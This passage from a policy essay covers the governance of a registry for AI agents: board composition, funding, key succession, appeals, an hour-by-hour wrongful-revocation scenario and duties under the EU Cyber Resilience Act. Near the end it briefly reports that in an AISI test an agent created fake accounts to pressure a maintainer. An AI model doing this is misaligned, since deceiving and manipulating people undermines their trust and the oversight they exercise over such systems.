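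Suppose a registry's board has nine seats. If no company may hold more than two, three companies can form a majority. If the limit is one, it takes five. But five companies that all make agents may want the same thing, and no limit on individual companies can stop them from voting together. Reserving five seats for people who neither make nor sell agents would prevent those companies from forming a majority. A limit also needs a rule for mergers and job changes, because a company could exceed it by hiring somebody who already has a seat.

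A registry that reserves seats for users has to decide how to fill them. OpenSSL's users elect committees, but these only give advice. Agent Community, a group that wants to launch a .agent domain ending, promises early members a vote on standards and registration rules at no charge. Free membership makes voting open to more people, but it favours whoever can sign up the most supporters. A registry could instead limit voting to organisations that have had an agent registered for a year. It should also pay its outside directors, since a Google employee can attend board meetings as part of the job, but a hospital's supply manager usually can't.

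A third protection is to have different bodies write the rules, run the service and check the results. Agent Community plans to write the policy for .agent itself and leave registration, billing and technical work to a separate registrar. Such a split can fail, as it has with the CVE list, whose board has little control over the operator, MITRE, because it can't see MITRE's contract. The body that writes the rules should also hold the contract and be able to replace the operator.

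*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) takes the idea further and proposes separate branches for setting agents' tasks, carrying them out and judging the results, with a blockchain to keep the branches apart. The evidence is a case study worked out on paper. Ruan also has a stake in the design, because the system would use a token from Ruan's foundation.

Splitting oversight among several bodies costs money, and each body can blame the others when something goes wrong. Courtney and colleagues let one company run both the registration authority and the log in the Agent Name Service (ANS), though they hope different organisations will eventually run them.

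### Against neglect

A registry that has to stop thieves at any hour needs staff on duty day and night. One employee works about 1,750 of the 8,760 hours in a year, after weekends, holidays, illness and training, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes five employees and keeping two takes ten. Two is a sensible minimum, because one can look after the servers while the other takes calls from worried hospitals.

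Here is a possible budget, using the same $200,000 per employee as the OpenSSL example:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 10 duty staff | $2.0 million |
| 6 developers and managers | $1.2 million |
| Servers and protected key storage at two sites | $0.6 million |
| Lawyers and insurance | $0.5 million |
| Outside audit and security tests | $0.4 million |
| Appeals panel and paid outside directors | $0.3 million |
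| **Running cost** | **$5.0 million** |
| Saving for a reserve of one year's running cost, over five years | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$6.0 million** |

The figures are assumptions, but the total looks reasonable compared with what Let's Encrypt spent in 2020. It spent $3.35 million that year and did not have to investigate its customers or hear appeals.

Suppose first that eight AI companies pay $750,000 each. If one leaves, the other seven still pay $5.25 million, which covers the running cost if the registry stops saving. If four leave together, the registry is $2.0 million short each year. A full reserve of $5.0 million would cover that gap for two and a half years, but one year's savings would cover it for only six months. A registry is therefore easiest to pressure when it is new. Companies also risk little by threatening to leave, because one that stops paying dues may still have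 its agents listed.

Now suppose the registry charges $6 a year for each of a million agents. A hospital group with 2,000 agents would pay $12,000, or 0.2% of the total. If the group left, the registry would lose little income, but the group would lose its listings. But the draft by Courtney and colleagues also lets a platform register agents for its customers. A platform that registered 300,000 agents would pay $1.8 million, more than any two members combined paid in dues.

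| Who pays | Largest payer's share | What that payer loses by leaving | Yearly shortfall in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight members | 12.5% | Its vote, but perhaps not its listings | None |
| Each agent's user | 0.2% | Its listings | None |
| Users, but one platform pays for 300,000 agents | 30% | Little, if a rival registry takes its agents | $0.8 million |

A fee weakens the big AI companies only if they don't collect it. ICANN already pays for most of its work through small charges on domain names. The hospital should own its registration so that it can keep it when it changes platforms, much as the owner of a domain name can keep the name when changing registrars.

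Fees can also give a registry a reason to accept impostors, since it earns the same $6 a year from them as from any other agent. Charging for each registration instead of each year would penalise careful developers, because ANS requires a new registration whenever an agent's software changes. An agent updated weekly would cost $312 a year instead of $6. With only 50,000 agents at the start, the yearly fee would have to be $120, so the registry would need dues or grants for the first few years, with a fixed date for ending them.

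A government can help fund the code without owning it. The annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) measures success partly by the share of programs on an EU list of critical dependencies that get support from an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument".

If the money runs out anyway, someone else has to take over. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, prepares for this by requiring the companies that run newer domain endings to deposit copies of their data with a third party every day, and by keeping emergency operators on standby. It also made applicants set money aside to pay for several years of basic service after a failure. It first used an emergency operator in 2017, for .wed.

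An agent registry would also have to hand over its signing keys, which is more dangerous. If the successor keeps a copy of the secret key, a thief has two places to steal it from. Under the ANS draft, a registration authority can record a new public key with the log before it takes effect. It would be safer for a registry to record its successor's public key in the same way, so that everyone's software would already recognise it and the old secret key would never have to move. The charter would still have to specify who can declare that the registry has failed, or a rival could take it over during a short outage.

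An overseer with money and keys still needs someone who can make a decision. PHP's security team is moving from consensus to majority votes, but even a majority can be hard to reach at night. Suppose a committee has five members, each with an independent 60% chance of answering the phone at 3 a.m. All five would answer on about 8% of nights and at least three on about 68%, so a majority vote would be impossible almost one night in three. The duty officer therefore needs the power to suspend an agent without a vote, and the committee should have to confirm or cancel the suspension within a day.

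### Against unaccountable power

A rule could require a registry to tell an agent's owner immediately why it cut the agent off, and to publish the reason later. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain why they removed a post and to send the explanation to a public database. The database has received billions of these explanations, too many for anyone to read, and many contain little more than a standard phrase. A registry's explanation should at least give the rule it applied, the evidence, and the name of anyone who asked for the removal. If a court forbids the registry to name a government agency, it could still publish how many such orders it received that year.

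Deadlines protect people from a registry that acts too slowly. The CA/Browser Forum gives a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that someone has stolen the key, and five days for most other faults. The ANS draft sets a target of showing a revocation within five minutes, but only counts from the authority's decision, so a registry could meet the target even if it left a hospital's report unread all weekend.

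Domain names again provide a model for appeals. Since 1999, independent panels have decided disputes over who should hold a name. A case at the World Intellectual Property Organization costs at least $1,500 and takes about two months, during which the website can usually keep working. Appeals over AI agents would need to be faster, because a hospital whose purchasing agent is blocked can't wait two months for gloves. Another weakness is that the complainant chooses which organisation supplies the panel, and critics argue that this rewards organisations whose panels side with trademark owners. An agent registry could draw its panellists by lot instead.

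A panel can bind only parties that have agreed to the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish "federated" systems, where organisations accept shared rules before their agents meet, from open environments with no central authority. In a federated system, the registry's contract could give the hospital a right of appeal and oblige the distributor to respect the result. On the open internet, the panel could put the hospital back on the list but couldn't make a stranger's software accept the listing.

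Outside audits find problems that nobody has appealed against. The charter should give auditors access to delayed and rejected applications, which the ANS log leaves out. They don't need to read them all. If a registry mistreated 2% of applicants, the chance of finding at least one case in a random sample of 150 would be

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

DigiNotar passed its audits, so the choice of auditor also matters. If the outside directors choose the auditor and approve the fee, the registry's managers can't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

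### A wrongful revocation, hour by hour

On a Friday the hospital merges with a neighbour, and its lawyers change the owner's name on its domain. Under the ANS draft, monitors watch for changes in a domain's recorded owner, and the registration authority must revoke an agent if it finds that control of the domain has changed. Suppose the authority wrongly concludes that a stranger has taken over the hospital's domain. The table compares two invented charters.

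| Time | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | The registry revokes the purchasing agent and tells nobody | The registry suspends the agent and sends the evidence to two contacts at the hospital |
| 18:05 | The distributor's software starts to refuse the agent | The same |
| 19:00 | Nobody at the hospital knows | A hospital engineer proves control of the domain and of the agent's old key |
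| 19:30 | Nobody at the hospital knows | The duty officer lifts the suspension |
| Saturday, 02:00 | The agent tries to order gloves and fails | The order goes through |
| 08:00 | A manager orders by phone and fills in the registry's complaint form | The hospital carries on as normal |
| Monday, 09:00 | The registry's staff read the form and ask for documents | The registry publishes an account of its mistake |
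| Tuesday, 15:00 | The staff accept the documents but have no power to reverse the decision | The outside directors ask why the monitor's warning was enough |
| Thursday, 10:00 | A committee lets the hospital register again | |

The hospital loses its agent for 136 hours under the weak rules and for an hour and a half under the strong ones. At 100 orders a day, that is about 567 orders versus six. Very little of the longer delay comes from the technology, since the ANS draft aims to process a typical new registration in under two minutes. The hospital spends the rest waiting for people who are off duty or can't decide.

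If the duty officer had refused to lift the suspension, the strong rules would have let the hospital call a panellist that night and get a full hearing within a week.

The engineer has to pass a new domain check and prove they hold the agent's old key, because someone who had hijacked the domain wouldn't have the key, and someone who had copied the key couldn't change the hospital's domain records. A hospital that had lost its key during the merger would also fail, so the duty officer needs another way to check, such as phoning a number the hospital registered earlier.

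The strong rules also depend on a suspension that the registry can undo, but revocation in the ANS draft is final. The technical standard for lists of revoked certificates does include a temporary "hold". The CA/Browser Forum bans holds for website certificates, but its rules don't cover the private certificates that identify agents in ANS.

### What the law already requires

The law that most directly covers foundations like these is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, but it also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) describes a steward as an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software that businesses will use, and keeps it viable. Hosting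 the code or steering the project can count as support. The Linux Foundation would almost certainly be a steward for the ANS code, and it already publishes guidance for projects on what the Act will require.

A steward must have a written security policy that covers how developers handle and share information about vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with national authorities and show them the policy if they give a reason for asking. If it helps develop the software, it must also report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A foundation with no weekend staff would struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline.

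How much a steward must report depends on what it does. A document that the Eclipse Foundation shared for comment, drawing on the European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026, sets out three levels of duty for stewards that give non-technical support, provide computer systems, or do engineering work. A foundation that only holds a project's name would have less to report than one whose engineers repair the code.

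| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Stewards must report too, and the rest of the Act applies |

Stewards must report from December 2027, according to ENISA, which runs the reporting system. The text of the Act supports this, because the September 2026 date applies only to the article on manufacturers' reports, and the stewards' duty comes from a different article. TechTarget (2026) makes the common mistake of applying the September date to stewards.

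Manufacturers who break the main rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stewards face no fines, although an authority can order them to correct a breach. The exemption is understandable for a small charity that gives software away, but it means that a breach threatens a steward's reputation more than its finances.

The Act does much less for a hospital that depends on a live registry. A steward must report a severe incident only if it affects the systems the steward provides for developing the software. A break-in at the ANS code repository could qualify, but the theft of a live registry's signing key might not. If a company sold software that couldn't work without the company's own registry, the Act would treat that registry as part of the product. A separate EU directive covers larger cloud providers. None of the steward duties entitles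 the hospital to a reason for its revocation or to an appeal.

How a registry charges can also affect its legal position. Under the Act's preamble, charging a fee that only recovers a service's actual running costs doesn't by itself make the software commercial. But $1 of the $6 fee in the budget goes into the reserve, so the fee recovers more than running costs. A non-profit could rely on another passage, which exempts its development of open-source software if it spends any surplus on non-profit aims. A company charging the same fee couldn't. The Act also requires stricter checks for "important" products, which include software for managing identities or issuing certificates.

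### Where the rules conflict

The hardest conflict seems to be between stopping a thief quickly and giving an honest owner a hearing. Suppose someone reports that a thief controls the purchasing agent. The registry can suspend the agent immediately or spend an hour finding out whether the report is true. Let *p* be the chance that it's true, *T* the damage a thief does in that hour, *W* the hourly cost to an honest hospital of losing its agent, and *d* the hours it takes to get a wrongly suspended agent back. The registry should suspend first if

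*pT* > (1 − *p*)*Wd*, which means *p* > *Wd* / (*T* + *Wd*).

If *T* is $20,000 and *W* is $500, the registry can justify an immediate suspension under the strong rules (*d* = 1.5) when the report has a 4% chance of being true. Under the weak rules (*d* = 136), it would need to be 77% sure. A fast appeal therefore makes it safer to suspend an agent quickly. For an agent that orders urgent drugs, *W* might be $20,000, and the registry should be 60% sure before it suspends, even under the strong rules.

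A 4% threshold encourages false reports. A rival could have the distributor suspended every Friday night and lose little by it. The registry could make people sign their reports, publish the false ones afterwards, and require a second officer's approval to suspend the same agent twice in a month.

Openness can also conflict with security. A steward's report to the EU goes to a national response team and to ENISA, and the national team normally passes it on to other countries. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and PHP had to bring its October release forward after details of its flaws leaked. The Act lets the receiving team hold back a report in exceptional cases. A registry's charter needs a similar exception to the rule that it publish its reasons, with an expiry date so that an owner can't keep an embarrassing mistake secret for ever.

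Appeals can also overwhelm the people who hear them. AI agents can write thousands of plausible complaints, and PHP's security team has already spent much of its time on reports that led nowhere. In AISI's July test, an agent created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer. A registry could require a named person to sign each appeal and charge a deposit of, say, $200, which it would refund unless the panel finds the appeal frivolous. The hospital could easily afford the deposit, but a one-person business might not, so the panel should be able to waive it.
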